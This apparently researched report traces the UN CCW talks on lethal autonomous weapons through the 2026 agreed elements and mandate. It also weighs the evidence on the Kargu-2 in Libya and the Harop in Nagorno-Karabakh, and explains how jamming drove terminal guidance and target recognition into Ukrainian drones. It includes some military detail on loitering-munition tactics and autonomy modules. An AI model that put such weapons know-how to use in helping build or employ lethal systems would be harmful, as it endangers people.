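# How battlefield use of autonomous weapons overtook the talks on limiting them

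## What autonomous weapons are and what the Geneva talks have decided

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Some have been in service for decades. For example, the guns that defend warships against incoming missiles have an automatic mode in which they detect, track and fire on their own. Newer ones include small drones with a camera and image-recognition software. Critics call autonomous weapons killer robots, and diplomats use the abbreviation LAWS, for lethal autonomous weapons systems.

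Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 United Nations treaty whose protocols restrict or ban particular arms such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to every party to the treaty, has carried out the work. Over the same years, weapons with growing autonomy appeared, or were reported, on battlefields in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh, Ukraine and Gaza. The talks have produced a list of principles, a text of agreed elements and, in November 2026, two more years to develop rules, but no treaty. Whether use has overtaken diplomacy depends first on which weapons count as autonomous, and that depends largely on a few verbs in the definition.

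### Selecting and attacking a target

Official definitions mostly describe an autonomous weapon as one that selects a target and attacks it (soldiers and diplomats say "engages" it) with no human acting in either step. Sari (2026), a working paper, compares several definitions, including the US Department of Defense's and a draft by the chair of the Geneva talks. The draft covers weapons and components that together can "identify, select, and engage a target". Delegates spent two years arguing over whether to include "identify", and one draft left it out. *Target Selection by Machines*, a commentary from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at West Point, treats selection as the central function because it distinguishes an autonomous weapon from software that informs a human's choice of target, and from a weapon that only attacks a target a human has already chosen.

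A drone can have autonomy in flight, in target recognition and in the decision to attack. In flight, an autopilot holds the aircraft level, follows waypoints and brings it home when the radio link fails. In automatic target recognition, software compares what a camera, radar or radio receiver picks up with stored patterns and labels a shape as a tank or a signal as an air-defence radar. The decision to attack is autonomous when nobody has to act between the label and the strike, and only this makes the weapon autonomous in the Geneva sense. A drone that flies 500 kilometres unaided to fixed coordinates does not meet that definition, because a person chose the coordinates.

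Two technologies fall close to the boundary of the definition. Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone over the last stretch to its target, usually after a pilot has marked the target on a video screen. If the pilot has locked the software onto a truck, a human has selected the target, and the drone stays outside the definition. If the lock slips and the software settles on another truck nearby, the software has selected the target, whatever the pilot intended. An AI decision-support system proposes targets or priorities to people, who then order an attack with an ordinary weapon. It also falls outside the definition, even if the people approve its proposals in seconds.

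Remotely piloted drones such as the American MQ-9 Reaper are at one end of the range of autonomy in weapons. The crew flies the aircraft from a ground station over a satellite link. They watch the video, decide which vehicle is the target, mark it with a laser and release a missile. The missile steers itself to the laser spot, but it cannot select a vehicle.

The Israeli Harpy, on the market since the 1990s, is a loitering munition, an expendable uncrewed aircraft that circles an area, finds a target and destroys itself striking it. Before launch, the crew loads a flight plan and the kinds of radar signal to look for. When the aircraft's receiver picks up a matching signal, it homes in on the source and dives. The crew approves the search area and the class of target, but not the particular radar the weapon strikes. Few people today would call this artificial intelligence, but the definition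 of an autonomous weapon does not require it. A simple matching rule is enough, as long as the rule, rather than a person, determines which object the weapon strikes.

The human role is usually described in relation to a loop, the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it; the usual example is a warship's gun in automatic mode. With the human out of the loop, nobody can step in once the weapon is active, or at least not in time. The Reaper's crew is in the loop, while the Harpy's crew is out of it once the aircraft is searching.

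These terms describe a person's role in an attack but not how much that person knows. Someone who has ten seconds to decide and no information beyond the machine's own label for the target is still in the loop, even though their approval is only a formality. Many states and campaigners therefore ask for meaningful human control, which would require people to understand and direct an attack, not merely start or approve it. What would meet that standard is still disputed.

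The degree of human control can also change without any modification to the weapon. A weapon may have a latent capability to select and attack targets alone while its users still approve every strike. An outsider who examines the wreckage may be able to establish that capability without learning how the crew used the weapon.

### The duties that any attacker has

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to these weapons as to any others, and three of its duties recur throughout the Geneva documents. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take constant care by doing what is feasible to verify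 the target, choosing means that spare civilians as far as possible, and calling off the attack if the target proves not to be military or the harm would be excessive.

The Harpy shows where autonomy makes these duties harder to meet. A military radar signal is fairly good evidence of a military object, so distinction may pose little difficulty. But the receiver cannot detect a family sheltering beside the antenna. The people who launch the aircraft have to judge proportionality in advance, for a whole area and for as long as it circles, and the duty to call off an attack has much less effect when no one is watching. The duties still fall on those people and on their state. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that the Group revised from session to session, says that humanitarian law places its obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not on machines".

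### The record from 2013 to 2025

The parties to the CCW decide by consensus, without voting. A proposal passes only if no party objects, so a single party can block it, and every text that passes is one all parties could at least tolerate.

In 2013 the parties' annual meeting instructed its chair to convene an informal meeting of experts, according to the chronology in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and reported to the parties. At the end of 2016 the Fifth Review Conference, a larger meeting held about every five years, set up the GGE. The Group first met from 13 to 17 November 2017. It concluded that humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons, including autonomous ones, and that states remain responsible for what they deploy.

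In 2018 the Group drew up a list of possible guiding principles. In 2019 it added one on human-machine interaction, and the parties endorsed the list. Under the principles, humanitarian law continues to apply, humans keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, and states should assess risks while they design, test and deploy weapons. The principles did not prohibit any weapon that existing law allowed.

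The 2018 report also listed four options for states: make a legally binding instrument, make a political declaration, continue discussing human-machine interaction and existing law, or do nothing further on the ground that existing law suffices. The Group repeated the list in 2019 without choosing an option, and its papers of 2021 and 2022 included much the same options.

The next rounds produced less. The Group closed its 2020 work in April 2021 without a substantive report, and three further sessions in 2021 ended without consensus even on how to describe what delegates had discussed. The Sixth Review Conference, held from 13 to 17 December 2021, nevertheless kept the Group going, and the GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) opens with that decision. The report was short, and its main point, as Digital Watch summarises it, was that a state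 bears international responsibility for any wrongful act involving these weapons, as it does for any other wrongful act. In its more substantial 2023 report, the Group agreed that states must not deploy a system that cannot comply with international law, and that they should limit the types of target a system may engage and the duration and scope of its operations.

In November 2023 the parties gave the Group a more demanding task, which was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The CCW High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025) reproduces the decision. An instrument may be a treaty protocol that binds the states that ratify it, or a declaration that binds nobody, so "without prejudging its nature" kept all the 2018 options open. The Group was to meet for ten days a year, adopt its report by consensus and submit it to the Seventh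 Review Conference in 2026, though the parties asked it to finish before the end of 2025 if it could. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, from the Netherlands' Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, describes this as the Group's first three-year mandate.

Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the talks for all three years. At the second session of 2024 he proposed that delegates work on a single evolving draft, the rolling text, and they did so from then on. They did not finish it in 2025. That November, the parties' annual meeting shrank to one day after three regional groups failed to put forward a candidate to chair it. The meeting did little beyond settling the calendar for 2026.

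### The text of September 2026

The Group's last session ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. On the Friday evening, with some paragraphs still not agreed, In den Bosch proposed to "stop the clock", which formally keeps a meeting within its final day, and to reconvene at half past seven. The official adoption date is 4 September, although Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, says the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the result as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported the Dutch foreign minister's announcement that 128 states had reached consensus, and Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) gives the same number, which is the convention's entire membership. Under the consensus rule, a party that stays silent counts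 as agreeing, so the figure does not show how strongly states supported the text.

In den Bosch presented the report to the parties the following week. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he divided the agreed elements into a characterization of the weapons; a statement that humanitarian law applies, with related prohibitions; a requirement of control and human judgment; measures to reduce risk throughout a system's life; and provisions on responsibility and accountability.

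The characterization is in paragraph 25. In August the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that acts as guardian of the law of war, had argued that everything else depends on it. A working paper by the ICRC (2026) urged states not to narrow it. Hours before adoption, the chair read the Group's understanding of the paragraph into the record, according to a United Nations transcript. The words "is capable of" govern the whole definition, so neither the purpose for which a system was designed nor its primary function matters. The Group had considered and dropped proposals to include those criteria. A weapon with a latent capability therefore falls under the definition even if its owner always keeps a person in the loop.

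He also explained that a system still counts as autonomous if its crew gives it a category of targets and it determines which objects within that category to strike. The paragraph treats a "specific group of targets" differently if the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined the group themselves. His example was a particular formation that they have identified. On this reading, the Harpy is inside the definition, since its crew names a class of radars and the aircraft finds one, and the Reaper is outside. A harder case is a salvo of munitions that a commander sends against one identified tank column, with software assigning the tanks among them. The exception for a specific group seems to cover it, although no human has matched any munition to any tank.

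Another dispute concerned the word "lethal". The December 2025 draft covered a system even when someone used it only to injure or to damage objects. A later draft added the phrase "with lethal force", which Israel's delegate welcomed, according to a UN transcript. In a statement of 4 September, the chair said that a system capable of lethal force falls within the definition whenever someone uses it, whatever the effects. This answers most of the worry that the added phrase would create a loophole.

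To fall under the definition is not to be illegal. The December draft followed what delegates call a two-tier approach, with prohibitions for some systems and conditions for the rest. It prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering by nature, that are inherently indiscriminate, or whose effects the attacker cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. It also prohibited aiming them at civilians. For other systems it listed measures that states should take:

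- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command;
- limit the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of attacks the system may make alone;
- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission;
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable itself.

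According to Human Rights Watch, the adopted text keeps both the restrictions on systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law and risk-reducing measures of this general kind. Much else was removed in the last week. The December draft had a paragraph under which states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring systems that cannot be lawfully used. The chair removed it on 3 September. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another transcript, records his reasons. He said that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it is treaty language, and that "should" risked diluting obligations states already have. He left the matter to any future negotiation. Armenia's delegate regretted that the revised draft did not address transfers or the risk that others could obtain such weapons.

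Further cuts followed before adoption, several at the insistence of Russia and the United States. According to Human Rights Watch, the deletions included the references to design and development, the reference to ethical considerations, and the terms predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The text also narrowed from international law as a whole to humanitarian law, which leaves out human rights law. With the paragraph on manufacture also gone, the elements deal mainly with how armed forces use these weapons and only slightly with who may build or sell them. Legal reviews, which remain in the text, are a partial exception because states normally carry them out before fielding a weapon.

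The language on human control changed more gradually. According to Digital Watch's summary, a November 2024 version included a prohibition on using autonomous weapons that operate without "context-appropriate" human control and judgement. By December 2025, the draft had replaced the prohibition with a statement that such judgement and control "is needed" to ensure compliance with the law, followed by measures that states "should" take. That draft does not use the word "meaningful". UNODA's programme for the September session listed a side event with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title. The final text refers to control and human judgment, which the chair called a requirement.

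How much the text requires is open to argument. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that these words create no standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Its delegate added that "must", wherever it appears in the text, reflects obligations that each state already has. This reservation matters in practice because Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I of 1977, the treaty that sets out distinction, proportionality and precaution in most detail. A Lieber Institute commentary similarly concludes that the report does little more than restate existing law. This seems right for the prohibitions, since indiscriminate weapons were unlawful before paragraph 31. The definition is newer. States had argued since 2014 about how to describe the weapons under discussion, and 128 of them now have a common description,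 though the text leaves it open to revision.

The elements are not an instrument. The Group recommended that the Review Conference endorse them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions" and decide by consensus how the Group should carry on.

### The mandate of November 2026

Delegates came to the Seventh Review Conference with different ideas about how the talks should continue. Austria had told the preparatory meeting in September that another mandate to deliberate would settle nothing, and that the elements should become the basis for negotiating a protocol. Russia also asked for a new mandate, but wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion. Delegates with a negotiating mandate draft a legal text that governments can later ratify, while delegates with a discussion mandate write a report, as the GGE had done since 2017.

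The conference opened on 16 November 2026 and was due to close on Friday the 20th. It ended on Saturday with an agreement to hold further talks and develop rules within two years. The parties left open whether those rules will be legally binding, according to Reuters (*'Killer robots'*, The News International, 2026) and the Associated Press (*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, ABC News, 2026). The ICRC (2026) said it regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument.

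The new decision moves the experts' task a step beyond the 2023 decision, from elements of an instrument to rules, and sets a two-year term. It leaves the question of legal form where it was in 2023 and in 2018, when a binding instrument was one of four options. If the experts need the full term, they will finish in late 2028, fifteen years after the first mandate.

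## Telling autonomous capability from autonomous use in Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh

At the end of May 2021, news outlets began reporting that a drone in Libya might have hunted people down on its own, which no weapon was known to have done before. They relied on one paragraph in a 548-page United Nations document. Some commentators had already called Azerbaijan's autumn 2020 war with Armenia a turning point for autonomous weapons.

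Much of the coverage conflated three claims that each need separate evidence: that a weapon can select and attack targets on its own, that someone used it in that mode, and that it killed a person in that mode.

### What each claim needs

Autonomous capability is a property of the product, so a technical manual, a trial in front of outsiders or the software in a captured unit can establish whether a weapon has it, at least for that version. A sales brochure is weaker evidence. Wreckage without its software is also weaker evidence, because the same camera and processor could let a drone either follow a truck its pilot has marked or choose the truck itself, depending on the software.

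To establish whether a weapon was used autonomously in a particular attack, an investigator has to find out what the crew did before and during the flight, from the settings they loaded, the log of their control station or their own testimony. A crew may leave an autonomous mode off because they fear hitting their own side or don't trust the software.

To show that a weapon killed someone in autonomous mode, an investigator must link the victim to a particular munition, usually through fragments, a place and a time, and rule out other weapons firing in the same area. The investigator must then show that this particular munition was operating autonomously. Any such death would also be a case of autonomous use, so the claim of a death can never be more certain than the claim of use.

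### The Kargu-2 in the UN report

The Kargu-2 is a quadcopter loitering munition that one soldier can carry and launch. It weighs about seven kilograms, can fly for up to half an hour and has a range of about ten kilometres. STM, a defence company affiliated with the Turkish state, makes the weapon, and the Turkish armed forces have had it since 2018.

In *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*, published by Theatrum Belli, the French analyst Olivier Dujardin uses STM's sales material to reconstruct how the Kargu-2 normally operates. The operator flies the drone from a tablet. Software appears to recognise some objects in the video, such as people and vehicles. The operator marks one of them, and the drone follows it, then dives on its own when given a further order. The radio link stays up so that the operator can call off the attack, but jamming in the last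 few seconds will not stop the dive. Used like this, the Kargu-2 has terminal guidance and is not an autonomous weapon as the Geneva talks use the term.

In Libya, the weapon appeared on the side of the Government of National Accord, which the UN backed and Turkey armed. Forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar had attacked Tripoli, the capital, in April 2019. Turkey sent frigates, air defences, artillery, drones and military advisers. On 27 March 2020 the government's prime minister announced an offensive, and by early June its forces had driven Haftar's away from Tripoli.

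The *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) covers this offensive in paragraph 63. The Panel, which monitors the arms embargo on Libya for the UN Security Council, wrote that supply convoys and Haftar's retreating forces "were subsequently hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", and by other loitering munitions. It described the autonomous systems as "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition" and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

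Nearly everything written about the case interprets those two sentences, which are less precise than the headlines suggested. The "or" leaves unclear which weapons made which attacks. A munition that does not require a data link may still have had one at the time. Heat-seeking missiles also need no link after launch, although a person has usually chosen the target. Only "find" clearly goes further, since it implies that the munition looks for a target after launch, but the Panel called this a "capability", which does not establish that it was used.

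The date is also uncertain, because the Panel gives none for any Kargu-2 strike. Accounts usually give March 2020, and some put the attack on 27 March, but that is the day the prime minister announced the offensive. The Panel's table of embargo violations lists the weapon's transfer under 27 May, the day the Panel identified it. The attacks could have happened at any point in a retreat that lasted about two months.

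The Panel did not state which mode the Kargu-2 was in, or that it killed anyone. The next paragraph of its report mentions "significant casualties", but the sentence is about Pantsir air-defence systems, the vehicles that had been shooting down Turkish drones. The Panel attributed these losses to drones and autonomous weapons together. The Pantsir crews may well have died, but the Panel did not report it. Some readers nevertheless took the phrase as a report of deaths. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces, as a teaching case, an article in The Verge that took it to mean casualties among Haftar's forces.

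It is also unclear how the Panel knew what it reported. A footnote lists sources for the whole account of the campaign: confidential military contacts, reporting by the UN mission, two published analyses, the Panel's own analysis and commentary on social media. It does not link any of them to the sentences on the Kargu-2, whose only specific reference is to a one-page infographic in an annex. The Panel had much better evidence on the cargo ship *Bana*, which carried Turkish arms to Tripoli, and published tracking data, a fuel receipt, the testimony of three crew members and photographs from on board. The pandemic had restricted the Panel's travel, and it did not reach Libya until late November 2020, months after the fighting around Tripoli. Turkey gave no detailed answers to the Panel's questions about arms supplies.

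Specialists drew different conclusions from the same paragraph. Zachary Kallenborn, one of the first to report on it, told The Verge that it "heavily implies" the use of machine learning to pick targets. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, agreed that the Kargu-2 lends itself to autonomous use but said "we don't necessarily know if it was" used that way. He also pointed out that howitzers and long-range missiles were used in the same fighting, which makes it hard to attribute a casualty to any single weapon.

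Dujardin goes further and finds the Panel's account not credible. Dujardin's strongest argument is that knowing the drones flew without a link would have required radio-interception equipment nearby and advance knowledge of the frequencies, and witnesses on the ground are very unlikely to have had either. Dujardin suspects that the experts extrapolated from STM's brochures. This is a guess, but it would explain why the Panel's paragraph describes a capability and gives no particulars of an attack.

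Two of Dujardin's other arguments are weaker. Dujardin sees little point in flying the drone without a link, but overlooks jamming. The Panel lists an anti-drone gun, which usually works by jamming, among the equipment that had reached Haftar's side by 20 March 2020. Dujardin also argues that the technology did not yet exist, because drones could recognise only broad classes such as vehicles and people. But a weapon can select targets using a crude rule, as the Harpy does.

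*Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), says the drones could probably tell people from cars in a video but lacked features it associates with full autonomy, such as setting priorities among objectives or applying the legal principles of conflict. By that standard they were not quite killer robots. The definition that states agreed in September 2026 is less demanding, and a Kargu-2 that could recognise a vehicle and dive on it unprompted would meet it.

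Whether the drone was in autonomous mode may matter less legally than the headlines suggested. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the international lawyer Hitoshi Nasu argues that a commander can use such a drone lawfully by confining it to an area with no civilians. Nasu sees more difficulty with people who are wounded or trying to surrender, because the law protects them and image recognition may not detect them. The Panel described attacks on retreating forces, which would likely include both. It would therefore be useful to know who was hit and in what condition, but the Panel's paragraph doesn't include this.

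The Panel also listed a Harpy, the Israeli radar-seeking munition, among the weapons transferred to the government's side, with an identification date of 6 April 2020. Its autonomous capability is much better established than the Kargu-2's, but the Panel named no state as the supplier and did not mention a Harpy strike in its account of the campaign. The Polish manufacturer WB Group confirmed that a photograph of wreckage posted on social media the same month showed the fuselage of its Warmate loitering munition. According to Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, its operator is still unknown.

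### What STM told buyers and what it told critics

STM marketed the Kargu-2 as an autonomous weapon before the UN report. Bode and Watts, two researchers on autonomy and warfare, quote a promotional video from April 2018 that called it an "autonomous rotary wing attack drone" and promised that it could "autonomously fire-and-forget through entry of the target coordinates". Taken literally, that promise covers only autonomous flight, but the video also advertised real-time target detection and showed the drone identifying and striking a parked pickup truck. The Verge quoted other STM text that advertised machine learning for use against targets such as a "vehicle, person etc."

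In November 2020, after the Libyan offensive and before the Panel published its report, sUAS News' *KARGU Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2020) still advertised the weapon with "both autonomous and manual modes".

In June 2021, STM's general manager, Özgür Güleryüz, told the press that the Kargu drone could not select a target and attack "unless an operator pushes the button". In July, announcing the drone's first export, STM (2021) wrote that human operators had complete control of each mission and that the drone's autonomy was for "navigational purposes only". The same press release advertised a target recognition system, which seems to go beyond navigation. It also called the drone "combat proven", so STM was apparently willing to claim that the drone had been used in combat while denying that it attacked autonomously.

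The Turkish government also denied the report. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence-industry agency, as saying that the Turkish armed forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order. This does not fully answer the report, because the Panel attributed the offensive to Libyan forces with Turkish advisers, and Turkish military procedures may not have bound those forces. Turkey also had a separate reason to dispute the paragraph, since sending the drones to Libya violated the arms embargo.

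Bode and Watts conclude that STM most probably changed its description of the drone, not the drone itself. The timing supports them, but this is still an inference, because outsiders could not have seen an autonomous mode or a software update that removed it. Both before and after the report, STM described a drone that recognises classes of object and strikes moving targets, and in June 2021 Güleryüz said that the software helps to designate and tell apart "humans, animals, vehicles". The dispute is over whether the drone needs an operator's approval to attack, and nothing STM has published explains whether that approval is built into the machine or is a setting that a user could switch off.

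### Azerbaijan's loitering munitions in 2020

Azerbaijan and Armenia fought over Nagorno-Karabakh, a disputed region inside Azerbaijan's recognised borders, from 27 September to 10 November 2020. Unlike the Panel in Libya, outside observers had plenty of material. Azerbaijan's defence ministry posted news of its drone strikes every day and showed them on large screens in Baku. Bode and Watts give these estimates of its Israeli-designed loitering munitions, with the stocks taken from the arms-transfer database of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute:

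| Munition | Estimated stock | Weight | Maximum range | Maximum time in the air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harop | 50 | 135 kg | 200 km | 9 hours |
| Orbiter 1K | 80 | 13 kg | 100 km | 2.5 hours |
| SkyStriker | 100 | 35 kg | 100 km | 2 hours |

Azerbaijan's stock of SkyStrikers is particularly uncertain because it also built them at home. We also do not know how many of the roughly 230 munitions flew in the war. Reports that Azerbaijan used the SkyStriker are unconfirmed, although open-source researchers counted three that had crashed and been captured.

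The best-known tactic of the war involved the Harop, a successor to the Harpy that adds cameras to the radar seeker. Azerbaijan reportedly converted old Soviet An-2 biplanes to fly by remote control and sent them towards Armenian air defences. When the crews switched on their radars to track the biplanes and shoot them down, they gave away their position. A Harop circling in the area picked up the signal and dived on its source. Video from October 2020 appears to show a Harop destroying the radar of an S-300 long-range air-defence system.

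Some analysts say the Harop homes in on radars autonomously, as the Harpy does. Its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), calls it a human-in-the-loop system in which the operator directs the aircraft to an area, "uses the video image to select a target", and attacks. Both accounts fit what happened to the radars. The seeker may have steered the munition all the way to the radar, or it may have located the general area, where an operator then found the radar on the screen. Bode and Watts think the Harop may be able to strike without human assessment, even if its users keep a person in the loop.

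IAI's word deserves somewhat more weight here than STM's. The company openly markets the Harpy as an autonomous weapon, so it does not seem to be hiding autonomy in general, and it did not adopt its description of the Harop in response to a scandal. But IAI was not in the control station, so it can only describe how it intends the weapon to work.

Early in the six weeks, Azerbaijan seems to have used loitering munitions mainly against radars and missile launchers. Later it used them against artillery positions, armour, supply lines and soldiers in assembly areas. Autonomous attacks on soldiers and trucks would be more troubling, because these are harder than radars to tell from civilians and civilian vehicles. On the evidence, such attacks are also less likely, since only the radar strikes resemble something that a fielded weapon was already known to do alone. A field gun or a group of soldiers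 gives off no radar signal for a seeker to match, so either a person picked the target from the video or image-recognition software did.

Published accounts of the two smaller munitions describe both autonomy and human control. Elbit Systems has advertised the SkyStriker, in a single sentence, as "fully autonomous" and as striking "operator-designated targets". An Elbit official described the operator's part as "really just dragging an icon on the screen", and the company says the operator can abort until two seconds before impact. Trade-press coverage in 2015 said the Orbiter 1K could scan an area, detect a target and destroy it independently, but a later description has an operator flying it or watching its video throughout. Its brochure lists "soft-shell and human targets" among those it is meant to strike. These accounts indicate that both munitions probably automate the final dive and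 that a person normally chooses the target. It is unclear whether either could operate without that person.

About 4,000 Armenian soldiers died in the war. Loitering munitions probably killed some of them, but nobody can say how many. The open-source lists of destroyed Armenian equipment do not identify which loitering munition hit each item, and Azerbaijan was also flying remotely piloted Turkish Bayraktar TB2s.

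An earlier round of fighting in the same region produced a better-documented case, with the weapon, the place and the number of dead all on record from at least one side. In April 2016, four years before the Libyan offensive, an Azerbaijani Harop struck a bus carrying military volunteers and killed seven of them, according to a spokesman for Armenia's defence ministry. Time magazine raised the possibility that the seven were the first people killed by a killer robot. But a bus does not emit a radar signal, and on IAI's account an operator would have picked it out on a screen. The deaths were reported without evidence of which mode the Harop was in.

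### Why the mode leaves so little trace

A drone's software determines whether it dives autonomously or on an operator's order, and observers on the ground cannot see the difference. Kallenborn said that "the Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually."

Even a complete recording of the radio signals around an attack would not show whether a person or the weapon chose the target, unless investigators could decode the commands. If the signals stopped in the last few seconds, the drone may have selected the target itself, or a pilot may have marked a truck before jamming cut the link. A busy channel could mean that someone was piloting the drone, or that a soldier was watching its video while it chose its own target. Video has the same limitation. Footage from the camera of a munition that blew itself up must have been sent to the ground over a link, so somebody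 could have been watching, but they did not necessarily pick the target.

A munition that works destroys most of the physical evidence. Those that crash or fail to explode leave more to examine, and the captured SkyStrikers could in principle have shown what their software was able to do. But UNIDIR warns that even inspecting the inside of a weapon may not give a clear answer. The attacker controls the settings, logs and crews that could establish whether a weapon was used autonomously. This would also hinder anyone checking compliance with a treaty.

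With so little direct evidence, observers rely on what manufacturers say, and manufacturers have reasons to say different things to different people. Armies buying small attack drones want weapons that one soldier can use after modest training and that still hit their targets when the enemy jams the link. Calling a drone "autonomous" tells buyers it can do both, and makes a quadcopter with a camera sound more advanced. To journalists, campaigners and foreign governments, the same word suggests a machine that kills by itself. Bode and Watts interpret STM's change of language as an attempt to limit damage to its reputation, and point to surveys in up to 28 countries between 2017 and 2021 that found steady public opposition to autonomous weapons.

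Makers can often call a weapon "autonomous" without lying outright, because the word covers flight and steering as well as the choice of target. The word was back in STM's publicity by July 2025. In a press release on a Kargu that homes in on radio signals, STM (2025) quoted Güleryüz calling it "a fully autonomous, smart electronic warfare solution". In the same statement, Güleryüz said the drone had located the pilot of an enemy drone in a field test and attacked "under operator control". STM's *KARGU and ALPAGU Head to Europe* (2026) announced the Kargu's first sale to a European country, as part of an "integrated autonomous systems project".

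According to UNIDIR's commentary, a contractor's boasts about artificial intelligence are often no more credible than a user's assurance that a human is always in the loop. That is a fair starting point, but an admission that doesn't benefit the company is more credible. For example, Güleryüz said in the middle of a denial that the software tells humans from vehicles. For Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh, such remarks are almost entirely about what the weapons could do, not whether they were used autonomously.

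In the table below, "probable" means several indications support the claim, but none is technical proof. "Possible" means the evidence fits both the claim and its opposite. "Not shown" means the published accounts give no real evidence for the claim.

| Case | It can select and attack targets alone | Someone used it in that mode | It killed someone in that mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Probable | Possible: the UN Panel implies it without giving evidence | Not shown: the Panel reports no deaths from it |
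| Harop, Nagorno-Karabakh, 2016 | Possible against a bus, which emits no radar signal | Not shown | Not shown: Armenia reported seven dead, but the mode is unknown |
| Harop, Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | Probable against radars, possible against other targets | Possible against radars | Not shown |
| Orbiter 1K and SkyStriker, Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | Possible | Not shown | Not shown |

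## How jamming pushed autonomy into drones in Ukraine

The evidence on Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh came mostly from brochures, videos and wreckage. In Ukraine, the people who build and fly the drones have talked to researchers at length, often about which steps of an attack the software performs. Their accounts also show that engineers automated those steps because radio jamming cut pilots off from their drones and left them unable to perform the steps themselves.

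Drones now carry out most attacks in this war. Richard Thomas (2026) reports in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, put their share of battlefield strikes at 95 percent.

### How a drone finishes an attack without its pilot

Most Ukrainian-built drones at the front are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching live video from an onboard camera. Many carry explosives and crash into the target. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Interviewees said that the pilot flies entirely by hand, that the signal can lag by two to three seconds, and that hills or buildings can block it. Both armies also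 jam drones by broadcasting strong radio noise on the frequencies that carry the pilot's commands or satellite navigation. Ukrainian jammers frequently disrupt Ukrainian drones too.

Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cut a drone's link to its pilot within roughly 200 to 300 metres. A pilot who has had good control for several kilometres then loses it during the final approach. Terminal guidance solves this problem by letting the pilot hand control to software before the drone enters the jammed zone.

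One of the most widely used systems is the VGI-9. Before the mission, the crew enters a PIN, without which an enemy who captures the drone cannot use its targeting function. The pilot flies to the area and searches for a target using an enlarged section of the video. Once the pilot locks on, the onboard computer takes over and steers the drone into a dive at the selected point, even if the target is moving at up to 80 km/h. The pilot can still adjust the drone's aim while the link lasts, for example towards thinner armour, but the dive continues if the link fails. The Fourth Law, another Ukrainian company, makes a similar module that cost about $50 to $100 when CSIS described it. In this module, one algorithm tracks the target, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps updating the target's outline as it moves.

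With either system the pilot still chooses the target, but has to do so earlier. A pilot steering by hand over a working link can turn the drone away until just before impact, for instance if soldiers in a trench raise their hands or a civilian car pulls alongside a targeted truck. Once the drone has locked on to a target and lost its link, nobody can call off the attack.

A target lock doesn't help if the pilot loses contact with the drone before finding a target. Russia's larger, generator-powered jammers cover much wider areas. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) cites the head of a Ukrainian drone company, who said in summer 2024 that Russia was jamming along the front line rather than near the targets, which made it hard to stay connected after launch. The VGI-9 offers a partial remedy called cruise control, which holds the drone's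 height, speed and direction until it gets past the jamming, where the pilot may get the picture back. If the picture does not return, the attack can succeed only if onboard software finds the target.

ZIR, a Ukrainian company, sells an automatic target recognition module the size of a bar of soap. Its software can detect a target and lock onto it from a kilometre away. It recognises tanks, artillery, trucks and infantry, as well as minivans and civilian cars. According to CSIS, crews can combine the module with an open-source autopilot and load a mission to find and attack targets within a set zone without any communication. Crews who use it this way choose the zone before launch, much as a Harpy crew does. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, described a plan with the same goal, in which the pilot launches the drone and marks a waypoint on a map, and the drone does everything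 else in radio silence.

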